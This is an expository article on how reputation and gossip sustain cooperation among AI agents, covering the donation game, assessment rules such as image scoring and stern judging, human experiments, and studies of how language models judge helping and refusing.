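# Reputation and gossip among AI agents, and how shared norms emerge from them

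## Background: cooperation among agents who rarely meet twice

Reputation is the set of evaluations that others hold of an individual, and gossip is the exchange of information about third parties. *Four Puzzles of Reputation-Based Cooperation* (Giardini, Balliet and colleagues, 2021) defines them in roughly these terms and treats them as a large part of the explanation for how people cooperate with strangers. AI agents, programs that act on behalf of a person or a company, have begun to face the same problem. An agent that has never dealt with its partner before and doesn't expect to again can rely only on other agents' reports.

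One example is a large online market in which some agents buy and others sell. Experimental versions already exist. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes one built at Microsoft, in which customers' agents search for businesses, exchange messages with the businesses' agents, receive order proposals and pay. In *Project Deal*, the AI company Anthropic ran a one-week classified-ads market for employees in its San Francisco office, with agents representing both buyers and sellers.

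A selling agent advertises high quality, which costs more to supply than low quality, and the buying agent learns what it has bought only after paying, as in the simulated market of *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026). If the two also never meet again, a condition that Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) impose on a different market in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, the buyer cannot punish cheating by staying away next time or reward good quality with a second order. The seller then has every reason to ship the low-quality version, and a buyer that expects this has every reason not to buy, so a trade that would have benefited both does not happen. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) reports something similar in one-shot markets among agents running on GPT-5.1, which broke down when sellers bore no liability, though part of the trouble was that the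 sellers regularly made offers on which buyers could expect to lose.

A cheated buyer can still tell other buyers what happened, and they can then refuse to deal with the seller, so a seller that cheats risks losing future sales.

### The donation game

Theorists usually study this problem in a simpler form, the donation game. Each round pairs agents at random and makes one the donor and the other the recipient. The donor can give up an amount c to give the recipient a larger benefit b. If the donor refuses (or "defects"), both get nothing. Zhu and colleagues set c = 1 and b = 5, and in their version agents alternate between donor and recipient, always with a new partner. If everyone helps, each agent's payoffs run −1, 5, −1, 5 and so on, an average of 2 a round, compared with 0 if nobody helps. Yet in any single round, a donor does better by 1 if it refuses.

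Direct reciprocity sustains cooperation when the same two agents meet repeatedly: I help you because you helped me, and I stop if you stop. Indirect reciprocity does not require a second meeting. Agents help those who have helped others, and each expects its return from a third party, who must somehow learn of the help, rather than from the agent it helped.

Whether the return justifies the donation depends on the discount factor γ, the weight an agent gives to a payoff one round later relative to the same payoff now. At γ = 0.99, the value Zhu and colleagues mostly use, 5 units in the next round are worth 4.95 now, so a donor should give up 1 unit to secure them. At γ = 0.1 they are worth only 0.5, so the donor does better by refusing. The break-even point is γ = c/b, which is 0.2 here.

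An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per agent, such that no agent gains by changing its own strategy alone. Universal refusal is always an equilibrium in this game, because a lone helper loses 1 and gains nothing if everyone else refuses regardless of what they hear. Cooperation can also be an equilibrium if everyone sees every act and every agent helps until somebody refuses, after which all refuse forever. A donor that helps then gets −1, 5, −1, 5 and so on, with a discounted sum of (γb − c)/(1 − γ²), or about 198. A donor that refuses gets 0. This cooperation breaks down if the agents know which round is the last, since the final donor has nothing to gain by helping, so the donor before it has nothing to gain either, and so on back to the start. It also breaks down if only the recipient learns what the donor did, because the two will not meet again and the donor's choice can't affect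 its later payoffs.

Game theorists usually also require the equilibrium to be subgame perfect, meaning that the strategies remain best replies after every possible history, including histories that would never occur if everyone kept to the plan. This rules out empty threats, since a threat to refuse cheats deters nobody unless the agent that has to carry it out would want to when the time came. The all-refuse-forever strategy meets this requirement, because once everyone else has stopped helping, helping lowers an agent's payoff by 1 and brings nothing in return. But under this strategy, one lapse ends cooperation for the whole population. The strategy also discourages gossip, because if only the recipient can report a refusal, the recipient does better to hide it than to report it and lose all future help.

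A threat aimed only at the culprit, where agents help anyone with no reported refusal and refuse the rest, looks more sensible but is not credible. Zhu and colleagues use this rule in their proof that public gossip can support cooperation, and they assume that recipients truthfully report what the donor did. Their proof does not work through the case where a donor with a clean record meets a recipient with a bad one. The rule requires the donor to refuse, but the recipient then truthfully reports the refusal, which spoils the donor's record, and nobody helps the donor again. If the donor breaks the rule and helps, it loses 1 but keeps its clean record and the stream worth about 198 that comes with it, so it will help.

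Gossip may still sustain cooperation, but not when agents punish individuals and reports describe only the act. If witnesses did not fault a donor for refusing a known defector, the donor could carry out the threat without damaging its own reputation, but reports would then have to include a judgement of the act.

### From one act to the next decision

Zhu and colleagues give the parties useful names. The actor is the agent that acts, the witness is the agent that sees and reports the act, and the audience is everyone who receives only the report. In the donation game, the donor is the actor and the recipient is the witness.

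Suppose agent A is the donor and refuses to help agent B. B observes this because the 5 units do not arrive. B then judges the act as good or bad using its assessment rule, the rule by which an observer turns an act and its context, which may include who the act was done to, into a good or bad reputation. (Many papers call this rule alone a "social norm", which causes some confusion.) Next, B sends a message that reports the act ("A refused"), gives its judgement, or does both. The message can be a reputation signal, which is a short coded report such as one bit or a score, or a gossip message, which is a natural-language report about an agent who is not being addressed.

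Agent C, in the audience, receives the message and updates its opinion of A. If the message contained only the act, C has to apply its own assessment rule. If it contained a judgement, C can adopt it, discount it or ignore it. A's reputation is public if all agents end up with the same opinion of A, and private if each observer holds its own. In the next round, A is a recipient paired with C. C applies its action rule, which determines whether an agent helps given its partner's reputation, and refuses. A has saved 1 and then lost 5, which at γ = 0.99 leaves it 3.95 worse off than if it had helped. C's refusal is also an act, witnessed by A, that must be judged.

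Most formal models simplify the middle of this sequence. As Giardini and colleagues point out, they tend to treat a report as being as reliable as seeing the act, and to assume that everyone receives it. The models also depend on A being recognisable in the next round. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, analyse agents that can exploit a good reputation by cheating once and then start again from a penalised position, perhaps under a new identity. The smaller the penalty for restarting, the less reputation can deter cheating. In the donation game, if agents can change names without penalty and donors help anyone without a bad report, an agent could refuse every time it was donor, change its name after each refusal, and still collect 5 every time it was recipient.

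### Agreeing about an agent and agreeing about a rule

An action rule and an assessment rule together form a norm when most of a population follows them and expects others to do so. In lecture notes on indirect reciprocity, Hilbe similarly describes social norms as rules for what people ought to do and for what should follow if they misbehave. Norm alignment is the degree to which agents apply the same assessment rule. It is easily confused with agreement about a particular agent, which is weaker.

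Suppose C counts every refusal to help as bad, while another agent, D, counts a refusal as bad only if the agent who was refused was in good standing. A refuses B, who is in good standing. C and D both judge A bad, and an onlooker might well conclude that they share a norm. Then A refuses E, a notorious defector. C judges A bad again, but D approves of the refusal. Their rules differed from the start, but the first case could not reveal the difference. An onlooker could also mistake a shared norm for two different ones, because two agents with identical rules will disagree about A if one saw A help and the other heard a false report that A had refused.

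Gossip can make agents' opinions converge without aligning their norms. If D hears C's verdict on A and copies it, their opinions of A match, but D's rule doesn't change. For the message to change D's rule, D would have to infer something general from it, such as that C blames agents even for refusing to cooperate with a defector, and then apply that to the next case. To show that gossip aligns norms, researchers need to test agents on acts they would judge differently under the rival rules, preferably acts by agents nobody has gossiped about.

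### Language-model agents

In the classical models, the rules that agents follow are explicit and a researcher can read them off, but this isn't possible with a language-model agent. A large language model is a program, trained on a great deal of text, that continues whatever text it receives. An agent combines the model with software that supplies a description of the situation and carries out the reply. In the set-up of Zhu and colleagues, a donor receives a text with the rules of the game, the objective of maximising its own discounted payoff, a record of its past rounds and a log of all public messages so far. It must answer "cooperate" or "defect", with a short justification. The recipient then receives a similar text and answers with a public message of fewer than 150 words, which the software adds to the log. Because the agent receives gossip as part of its input, the experimenters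 need not program any reputation variable. But nobody has written down the agent's assessment rule either, so the experimenters have to infer it from what the agent writes and whom it helps.

### Where the ideas come from

The modern theory starts with Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring*. They simulated 100 players and drew 125 random pairs per generation, so each player had 2.5 interactions on average and almost never met a partner again. Every player had a public score, which rose by one when it helped and fell by one when it refused, and helped only those whose scores met its own threshold. Players left offspring in proportion to their payoffs. In the run they describe, after 166 generations the only surviving strategy was to help exactly those with a score of zero or more. With occasional mutations, the population instead cycled endlessly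 between cooperation and defection. Nowak and Sigmund also showed that cooperation can only be sustained this way if the probability of knowing the recipient's score exceeds c/b, where c is the payoff the helper loses and b is the payoff the recipient gains. For c = 1 and b = 5, that probability must exceed one in five.

In *Normative Reputation and the Costs of Compliance*, Castelfranchi, Conte and Paolucci (1998) simulated agents that moved about a grid looking for food. Norm followers did not attack an agent that was eating its own food, whereas cheaters attacked anyone weaker than themselves. When norm followers could learn about cheaters only from their own encounters, they ended with an average strength of 3,764 against the cheaters' 5,973. Letting them pass on what they knew to neighbours they believed to be respectful removed most of this disadvantage. The averages were then 4,734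 and 4,968, a gap smaller than the standard deviation of either figure.

Conte and Paolucci went on to distinguish image from reputation, which most game theorists treat as one thing. An agent's image of another is its own evaluation, which it believes. Reputation, in their sense, is a belief about what others are said to think. Sabater, Paolucci and Conte (2006), describing *Repage*, a program that stores the two separately, give the example of someone who likes a man but reports that others call him a cheater. An agent can accept that an evaluation is circulating without agreeing with it, so a reputation can spread through a population even if most of its members think it undeserved. It may be useful for agents to pass on evaluations they don't believe. *Reputation for Complex Societies* (Giardini, Conte and Paolucci, 2017) cites a simulation in which social knowledge soon stopped circulating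 when agents transmitted only their own evaluations. But passing on other agents' evaluations makes it harder to trace the witness's judgement. When C hears that A is bad, the sender may have applied an assessment rule to something A did, or may only be repeating what it heard.

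## Reporting the act and reporting a judgement of it

A message that A refused to help B leaves out B's own record, which matters when agents have to punish one another. Zhu and colleagues analyse what cooperation self-interested agents can sustain in the donation game, depending on who sees what. Their argument for gossip fails at the step where the audience would need to know why a donor refused.

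### What public information makes possible

Zhu and colleagues prove that universal refusal is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium if the agents know which round is the last, or if only the donor and the recipient see what the donor did.

Their proof for the second case assumes that agents react only to public information. This excludes a possibility that would matter in a small population. After A refuses B, B might refuse others, who might refuse others in turn, until the refusals came back to A. The rule that no two agents meet twice prevents this, because an endless game then needs an endless supply of partners, and the refusals never get back to A.

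For a game with no known end, Zhu and colleagues give the same condition for cooperation, γ ≥ c/b, whether everyone sees every act or each recipient broadcasts a message about the donor. The value of helping follows from grouping a donor's payoffs in pairs of rounds, a cost c and then a benefit b. Each pair is worth γb − c at the time it begins, and the pairs begin two rounds apart, so the whole stream is worth

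(γb − c)(1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …) = (γb − c)/(1 − γ²).

With c = 1 and b = 5, this comes to 1.5/0.75 = 2 at γ = 0.5 and about 198 at γ = 0.99. A more patient donor values the stream far more, but whether a donor wants it depends only on the sign of γb − c.

Even above the threshold, universal refusal remains an equilibrium, with or without gossip, so the agents face a coordination problem. Suppose a share p of donors help agents with a good reputation and refuse the rest, while all other donors refuse everyone. An agent that helps now can expect γpb in the next round, so helping is worthwhile only if p is at least c/(γb). This minimum share is just over 20% of donors at γ = 0.99 and 40% at γ = 0.5. Below it, an agent loses by helping, even though it would gain if everybody helped. The condition resembles the one that Nowak and Sigmund found for image scoring, with the share of discriminating donors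 in place of the probability of knowing a recipient's score.

### The donor who has to carry out the punishment

In Zhu and colleagues' gossip proof, donors refuse anyone who has reportedly refused someone else. This strategy fails when a donor with a clean record meets a reported defector, because refusing the defector would spoil the donor's own record.

A doesn't have to be very patient for the failure to occur. Even if A helps E once and refuses from then on, it gains γb − c, which is 1.5 at γ = 0.5 and 3.95 at γ = 0.99. If it refuses E, it gets at most 0. So the condition that makes cooperation worthwhile, γb > c, also makes A unwilling to punish E. A is indifferent only when γ = c/b.

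E can anticipate this. If donors with clean records will help E anyway, E loses nothing by refusing, so it has no reason to help anyone.

The proof also contains a smaller error. The strategy still requires E to help recipients with clean records when E is the donor, but nobody will ever help E again, so E would lose c and gain nothing. Letting agents with bad reports refuse everyone is an easy fix, but it does not solve A's problem.

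The strategy would also fail if donors followed it and refused E even though refusing hurts them. Each of them would get a bad report, and the next donor each one meets would have to refuse it and get a bad report too. In a large population with alternating roles, E's single refusal leaves 2 agents with bad records one round later, then 3, 5, 8 and 13. After ten rounds there are 144, and all but E have bad records only because they punished someone.

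Making the bad record temporary doesn't solve this problem. If a donor's later payoffs depend only on whether it helped, it gains or loses as much by helping E as by helping an agent with a spotless record. Unless helping and refusing yield exactly the same total payoff, the donor therefore does best to help everyone or no one, and either way it doesn't single out defectors.

### Why collective punishment silences the victim

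Under the harsher strategy, everyone permanently stops helping after any bad report. A would then avoid this problem, but anyone who was refused help would have a reason to hide the refusal.

Suppose A refuses to help B in a population that has so far cooperated, and B will be a donor in the next round. If B falsely reports that A helped, B's future payoff is γ(γb − c)/(1 − γ²), which is 1 at γ = 0.5 and about 196 at γ = 0.99, compared with 0 if B tells the truth. A can therefore expect B to lie, and so saves c at no risk.

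### Letting the report carry a judgement

Both failures disappear if the recipient reports a judgement that takes its own reputation into account. This fix is not in Zhu and colleagues' paper, but it requires no change to their game.

In this model, every agent has a public reputation, either good or bad, and starts as good. After a donor helps or refuses a recipient, the recipient broadcasts a verdict that replaces the donor's previous reputation. Helping a good agent counts as good, refusing a good agent counts as bad, and refusing a bad agent counts as good. Helping a bad agent may count either way. Donors help good agents and refuse bad ones. Agents alternate between the two roles, so a verdict affects whether the donor receives help in the next round and is replaced when the donor next acts. Two rounds are therefore enough to compare a donor's options.

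- A donor facing a good recipient gets γb − c by helping and 0 by refusing. It helps if γ ≥ c/b.
- A donor facing a bad recipient gets γb by refusing and at most γb − c by helping. It is better off refusing, by at least c, whatever the value of γ.
- A donor that is itself bad faces the same two comparisons. After a lapse, its best course is to do what a good donor would do, and this restores its reputation.
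- A recipient's verdict affects only the donor, whom it will never meet again. The recipient's own reputation depends on its own acts, so it cannot gain by misreporting.

No agent can gain by departing from the strategy, whatever the current reputations, and the threshold is again c/b. But the punishment is much milder than before. At γ = 0.99, a donor that refuses a good agent forgoes 3.95 instead of 198. The threshold stays the same because every later pair of rounds in the long stream has the same sign as the first.

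The recipient, E, has no reason either to lie or to tell the truth, so even a small stake in the donor's reputation could lead it to give a false verdict. When E has just gone without help, the strategy still requires it to announce that the donor acted well.

The audience can make the judgement instead of the witness. If the report names the recipient and everyone in the audience knows the recipient's record, each agent can work out that the refusal was justified. In Zhu and colleagues' set-up, the messages go into a public log, so an agent that read the log carefully could often do this. The equilibrium requires that the evaluation take the act's context into account at some stage and that everyone reach the same evaluation. A verdict from the witness saves the audience from searching the log, but makes the audience depend on the witness's assessment rule. An act report with enough context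 lets each agent apply its own rule, but the resulting reputations will differ if the rules do.

Despite their proof, Zhu and colleagues write that "label-only gossip" (bare reports) "often fails" when agents need the context of norms or receive untruthful messages. They give this as a reason for having their agents gossip in evaluative language.

### Four assessment rules

Theorists of image scoring met the same problem more than twenty years ago. Roberts (2015), in *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, describes the dilemma: agents that withhold help from low scorers damage their own scores, while agents that help low scorers erode cooperation. (His own way out is to let agents choose whom to help, so that they can pass over a defector instead of refusing it when chance pairs them.)

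Milinski (2016), in *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions*, recounts that in 2001 Leimar and Hammerstein used a model with a more complex population structure and found that a strategy called standing, due to Sugden, did better than image scoring. In Sugden's version, everyone begins in good standing and loses it only by failing to help someone else in good standing. Panchanathan and Boyd (2003), in *A tale of two defectors*, then showed that image scoring cannot support indirect reciprocity once agents make errors, whereas standing is evolutionarily stable, meaning that a rare alternative strategy cannot spread in a population that uses it. However, an agent that uses standing needs more information than an image scorer, because it must know to whom others did something as well as what they did.

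*The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) uses the usual names for the distinction. A first-order rule depends only on the act, and a second-order rule also depends on the recipient's reputation. The table sets out four well-known rules. Its last two columns are for a donor that meets a bad recipient. They give the donor's payoff over the current round and the next, assuming that other donors help good agents and refuse bad ones, with c = 1, b = 5 and γ = 0.99.

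| Assessment rule | Helped a good agent | Refused a good agent | Helped a bad agent | Refused a bad agent | Payoff from helping a bad agent | Payoff from refusing a bad agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring (two-valued form) | good | bad | good | bad | 3.95 | 0 |
| Simple standing | good | bad | good | good | 3.95 | 4.95 |
| Stern judging | good | bad | bad | good | −1 | 4.95 |
| Shunning | good | bad | bad | bad | −1 | 0 |

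All four rules judge acts towards good agents the same way, so a population that never saw a refusal could not tell them apart. They differ only in how they judge donors who deal with bad agents. Under simple standing, such a donor is judged good whether it helps or refuses, while under shunning it is judged bad either way. Under stern judging, it keeps a good reputation only if it refuses.

Image scoring is the only one of the four under which the donor prefers to help the bad agent. Shunning makes the threat of refusal credible because the donor will end up bad whatever it does, so it does better by refusing. But a credible threat is not enough if agents sometimes make mistakes. Suppose A means to help B and fails. Under shunning, the next donor refuses A and becomes bad for it, the donor after that refuses this donor and becomes bad too, and so on. This chain continues without end at one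 refusal per round, although each agent recovers at its next turn by helping someone good. Agents that followed image scoring against their own interest would produce the same chain. Each new mistake starts another chain, and if mistakes only turn help into refusal, the number of chains never falls and cooperation eventually dies out.

Under simple standing or stern judging, the next donor refuses A once and keeps its good reputation, A helps at its next turn, and the punishment ends. Because both rules excuse the agent that punishes, the threat of punishment stays credible and the punishment doesn't spread.

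Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006), in *Stern-Judging*, arrived at stern judging by a different method, an evolutionary model in which natural selection, acting at more than one level, and mutation led to the rule. They attribute its success to its lack of ambiguity, with harsh punishment and prompt forgiveness. All the reasoning so far has assumed that observers hold the same opinions. How much cooperation each rule yields when they disagree is a separate question.

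### The leading eight

Ohtsuki and Iwasa searched for stable rules more systematically, in work published in 2004 and 2006. They allowed the judgement of a donor to depend on the donor's own reputation as well as on the act and the recipient's reputation. An assessment rule labels the donor good or bad in each of the eight possible situations, so there are 2⁸ = 256 such rules. A donor's decision can depend on its own reputation and the recipient's, which gives 2⁴ = 16 action rules. Eight of the 4,096 combinations, since known as the leading eight, achieve nearly full cooperation when errors are rare, and no agent can profit by switching to another way of acting.

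The eight rules agree on five of the eight verdicts. Four of these are that helping a good agent makes the donor good and refusing a good agent makes it bad, whatever the donor's own reputation. The fifth is that a good donor that refuses a bad agent stays good. The rules differ on how to judge a good donor that helps a bad agent, and a bad donor that helps or refuses one. Each of these three verdicts can be good or bad, which gives eight possible rules. In two of them, simple standing and stern judging, the donor's own reputation makes no difference. Image scoring and shunning are not among the eight only because they judge a good donor bad for refusing a bad agent.

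Tateishi and Imada (2026), in *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*, also identify justified refusal as one of the two features that the leading eight rules share. Reports can support one of these rules only if they distinguish refusal as punishment from refusal as cheating.

### Whether people look past the act

The human evidence is less clear than the theory. People do respond to records of acts. In an experiment by Wedekind and Milinski, which Milinski describes in his review, eight groups of ten Swiss students played under pseudonyms. Donors saw all of a recipient's earlier decisions, then chose whether to pay 2 francs to give the recipient 4. In seven of the eight groups, the recipients who received money had a higher average image score than those who received none. But this result is consistent with standing as well as scoring, since people who refuse often will usually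 have a bad reputation under either.

In 2001 Milinski and his co-workers designed an experiment to distinguish image scoring from standing. Each of 23 groups had six participants and a seventh player whom the experimenters had secretly told always to refuse help to others. Under either rule, nobody should help that player. The rules differ on how to treat people who refused him, since an image scorer would penalise them and a participant who followed standing would not. Over 16 rounds, participants penalised them almost as often as image scoring predicts and much more often than standing predicts. Those who had refused the seventh player also refused other people less often, as if to make up for it, which they would have had no reason to do if they had expected others to excuse them. They seem to have felt the same pressure as a donor with a clean record in Zhu and colleagues' game.

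In 12 of the groups, participants could see information about the context of earlier decisions, and in the other 11 they could see only the decisions. The extra information had no obvious effect. Milinski suggests this was because everyone had already watched all the earlier rounds.

He also offers a reason people might prefer the inferior rule. To decide whether a refusal was justified, an observer must know whether the person refused was in good standing. That may depend on whether that person's own earlier refusal was justified, and so on. An observer who is missing one piece of this history cannot decide. An image score of +15, however, is still clearly positive if the observer has missed a few interactions. If this is right, people may ignore context because it is hard to reconstruct, even if they think it relevant. A witness that knew the context and passed on a verdict would remove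 the difficulty, at least for an audience that trusted the witness's rule.

Later experiments, which Tateishi and Imada review, mostly find that people take context into account, especially after a refusal. Swakman and colleagues let participants pay to learn whom a person had helped or refused. Participants used this information when the person had refused, and were more likely to help someone who had refused a bad recipient than someone who had refused a good one. Yamamoto and colleagues asked people to evaluate described acts. Participants approved of helping anyone, disapproved of refusing a good person, and judged refusing a bad person as neutral. None of the four rules in the table has a neutral category. Ule and colleagues, however, found that conditional cooperators relied on the act alone about twice as often as on act and context together, although the context cost them little.

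Reviewers disagree about what some of the experiments found. Milinski cites the experiment by Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels as similar to his own. Tateishi and Imada count it as evidence for the opposite conclusion, because cooperation was highest when participants had information about context, and because people who had refused to help bad recipients received more help than those who had refused good ones.

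Tateishi and Imada's own experiment is the largest here with reported numbers. They showed 604 people in Japan 16 scenarios each, and varied whether a donor gave, whether the recipient had given in all of the last five rounds or in none, and which of two arbitrary groups each belonged to. The groups were based on a preference for paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. Participants rated the donor's reputation from 0 to 100. Donors who refused a good recipient scored about 16 points lower than those who refused a bad one. Donors who gave to a good recipient scored only about 4 points higher than those who gave to a bad one. When the donor had given, the effect of the recipient's record was about 6 points larger if both parties belonged to the participant's own group than if both belonged to the other. After a refusal, group membership made no clear difference.

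These ratings look like a weak form of standing, but the participants' stated intentions do not. When asked whether they would give money to the donor, participants were more willing to give to someone who had refused a good recipient than to someone who had refused a bad one. The ratings and the leading eight would suggest the opposite. Tateishi and Imada conjecture that five gifts in a row made the good recipients seem excessively generous, but say that they have no clear explanation. No money depended on the answer, but the result is still a reason not to infer someone's action rule from their assessment rule.

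Memory may explain the difference from the 2001 experiment. Milinski's participants had to follow a game while playing it, whereas Tateishi and Imada's had to pass a comprehension check first and then had everything they needed for each judgement in front of them. Tateishi and Imada raise this possibility but did not test it. More broadly, the review *Helping in humans and other animals* notes that there is little evidence that people practise indirect reciprocity outside the laboratory.

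### Gossip in place of observation

In most of these experiments, the experimenter gave participants the record. In *Gossip as an alternative for direct observation in games of indirect reciprocity* (Sommerfeld, Krambeck and colleagues, 2007), 14 groups of nine students wrote about one another instead. According to the summary in Sommerfeld's doctoral thesis, *Behaviour from an Evolutionary Point of View* (2008), the students described what they had seen truthfully, and readers took the comments as positive or negative, as the writers intended. Readers then helped people with positive comments and refused people with negative ones. Comments planted by the experimenters swayed readers even when they could also see the person's actual record.

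A second experiment measured how well such comments replace the record. Sommerfeld, Krambeck and Milinski (2008), in *Multiple gossip statements and their effect on reputation and trustworthiness*, recruited 132 biology students in Kiel and Vienna, in 11 groups of 12. A donor could pay €1.25 to give the recipient €2. After six rounds, each student saw the six decisions of three other players and wrote a comment of up to 50 characters about each of them. Each student then faced one recipient three times, without knowing it was the same person, once with the recipient's full record, once with a single comment and once with three comments by different writers.

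Three comments seem to have guided donors about as well as the recipient's full record. The lines the experimenters fitted to the results imply that, for a recipient who had helped only once in six rounds, about 37% of donors would help after seeing the record, 26% after reading one comment and 16% after reading three. For a recipient who had helped every time, the figures are 80%, 75% and 84%. By these estimates, three comments separated helpers from refusers more sharply than the record did, possibly because the writers had already turned a mixed list of decisions into a verdict, which was easier to act on. But this advantage is uncertain, because each line is fitted to only six points and the line for the full record fits them loosely.

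A reader may also take a verdict as more or less favourable than its writer meant it. The students rated how positive or negative the comments were, from 1 to 7. Writers' ratings followed the record closely, rising by about 0.7 for each additional act of help. But the writer's rating of a comment explained only 20% of the variation in readers' ratings of it. When Sommerfeld and colleagues averaged the ratings over three comments, the share rose to 39%. A single short comment therefore conveyed the writer's judgement unreliably, even though the students had the same instructions and the same simple acts to describe.

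The experiment could not show whether gossip conveys that a refusal was justified, because its design deliberately ruled out any standing strategy. Okada and colleagues came closer to the question by studying which information people choose to disclose. Tateishi and Imada report that most participants in that study passed on both the act and the reputation of the person it affected. However, the participants gave priority to the act, and when someone had helped, the people who received the information cooperated with the helper regardless of who had been helped.

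## Why witnesses disagree and how gossip brings judgements together

Witnesses can disagree because they apply different assessment rules. Researchers can estimate a language model's rule by describing many small episodes to it and asking it to judge each one.

### Language models as judges

Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, asked 21 models to judge people who had decided whether to help someone. A typical prompt tells the model that it knows two people, Wei and Mei, and that it thought badly of Mei when it last saw her. Mei now needs money to eat, and Wei decides not to help. The model must judge Wei "good" or "bad". They varied the wording, the kind of help, the names (16, from four regions), the decision and the recipient's reputation. This gave 43,200 prompts, or 10,800 for each combination of decision and reputation.

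The shares of "good" answers in the four combinations describe the model's assessment rule. In the order of the table's columns, these shares are (1, 0, 1, 0) for image scoring, (1, 0, 1, 1) for simple standing, (1, 0, 0, 1) for stern judging and (1, 0, 0, 0) for shunning. Real models fall somewhere between these rules, and six of the 21 are examples.

| Model | Helped a good person | Refused a good person | Helped a bad person | Refused a bad person | Nearest rule |
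|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.03 | Image scoring |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.14 | Image scoring |
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.69 | Simple standing |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.83 | Stern judging |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.46 | 0.01 | Between image scoring and shunning |
| Grok 2 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.72 | 0.51 | None |

Nearly every model approved of helping a good person and disapproved of refusing to. The exception was Llama 2 7B, a small, early model, which approved of 85% of such refusals. The models differed widely on refusals to help a bad person, with Llama 3.3 70B approving of 83% and Claude 3.5 Haiku of 14%. Agents running on these two models would seem to share a norm until someone with a bad reputation asked for help.

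Within most families of models, larger and newer versions moved from image scoring towards simple standing. But knowing who developed a model doesn't tell you much about which rule it follows. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet approved of 62% of refusals to help a bad person, more than four times the figure for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The 62% is uncertain because Sonnet often declined to give a verdict, especially on people who had refused to help, and the averages leave those answers out.

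The verdicts also depended on details outside the four rules. Almost all the models judged somewhat differently according to the gender and region that the names suggested, and the kind of help made a larger difference. Answers varied more when the prompt was vague ("Liam needs help.") than when it included the purpose of the help. Claude 3.5 Haiku was fairly consistent, but Grok 2 and Llama 3.3 70B were not. So two agents running on the same model could disagree about an act just because they had received different descriptions of it.

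Pires and colleagues then simulated populations of 100 in which everyone judged by one model's rule. Agents always helped, never helped, or helped only those they thought good, and they tended to copy whichever strategy earned more. Recipients gained five times what donors gave up, and errors occurred 1% of the time. When reputations were public, donors helped in about 96% of interactions in the long run under rules near stern judging, 75% near simple standing, 51% near image scoring and 24% near shunning. These figures are averages over a changing population, so 51% need not mean that half of the donors were helping at any given time. Only Llama 3.3 70B's rule came close to the maximum. GPT-4o's rule was close to simple standing but did worse than that would suggest, because it approved of a fifth of the refusals to help good people.

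With private reputations, the ranking reversed. Llama 3.3 70B's rule produced almost no cooperation, while Claude 3.5 Haiku's rule, which is close to image scoring, still produced a moderate amount.

Instructions in the prompt could change the rules models used to judge others, though not always in a useful direction. Pires and colleagues tried four instructions on a subset of the models. When told that its verdict could influence others and that the goal was to maximise cooperation, every model tested moved towards image scoring. Image scoring is a reasonable choice when reputations are private, but when they are public it produces much less cooperation than simple standing or stern judging. Asking the models to consider whether their verdict clearly rewarded cooperation made them all harsher on refusals. The effects of the other two instructions, to imagine being the donor and to imagine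 everyone judging as the model did, varied by model. When asked to imagine everyone judging as it did, Llama 3.1 8B called everyone bad, including people who had helped someone good.

All these models date from 2023 to early 2025. In *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are more recent but have also since been replaced by newer models. They used a three-player game in which each player may contribute to a common pool that is then multiplied and shared equally. The judge knows all three players' reputations. The researchers labelled the two actions X and Y so that the words "cooperate" and "defect" wouldn't influence the answer, and they ran each case 50 times.

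When given only the basic facts, both models approved of paying in and disapproved of withholding in almost every case, which is close to image scoring. When the prompt explained that some refusals can be acceptable, or summarised what the leading eight have in common, the models approved of withholding more often, mainly when both of the other players were bad. They seldom approved of it when only one was bad. That case matters most in Wei and colleagues' theory, because the most robust rules for such groups all follow the principle "all good, help; one bad, halt".

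These results do not continue the trend towards simple standing that Pires and colleagues found. But the two tests are too different to show that newer models have gone back to a cruder rule. In a group of three, withholding from one bad player also hurts the good one, so a judge might reasonably object to it.

### How one mistake spreads

Stern judging failed under private reputation even though everyone in the simulated populations used the same rule. In these populations, disagreements start when an observer makes a mistake, or when two observers have seen the same agent do different things. What happens next depends on the rule. Suppose all agents use stern judging, watch every act, and begin with a good opinion of everyone.

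1. A helps B. D mistakenly perceives a refusal and judges A bad, while everyone else judges A good.
2. C helps A. The others approve, because C has helped a good agent. D disapproves, because in its view C has helped a bad one. Nobody has made a new mistake, but D now disagrees with the others about two agents.
3. D meets A and refuses to help. D considers this a justified punishment. The others have watched D refuse an agent in good standing, so they judge D bad.

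Some disputes disappear. If A next helps someone whom everybody considers good, D and the others will agree about A again. But stern judging does not tend to reduce the total number of disputes. Two observers who disagree about a recipient will also disagree about the donor, whatever the donor does, while observers who agree about the recipient will disagree about the donor only if one of them makes a mistake.

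Let d be the probability that two observers disagree about a random agent, and e the small probability that exactly one of them misjudges a given act. After each agent has acted once, the probability of disagreement is roughly

d(1 − e) + (1 − d)e.

This is larger than d whenever d is below one half, so d rises to one half and stays there. A lower error rate only delays the rise. Once d reaches one half, an agent that helps is no more likely to win approval than one that refuses, so a defector loses nothing by refusing.

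Hilbe and co-workers studied this problem in a 2018 paper on private, noisy and incomplete information. According to Krellner and Han's *We both think you did wrong* (2023), the paper found that a single disagreement can spread through a population, even without further errors, until all opinions are bad or essentially random. Lin and colleagues report that it also identified conditions under which the leading eight become unstable once observers' information diverges.

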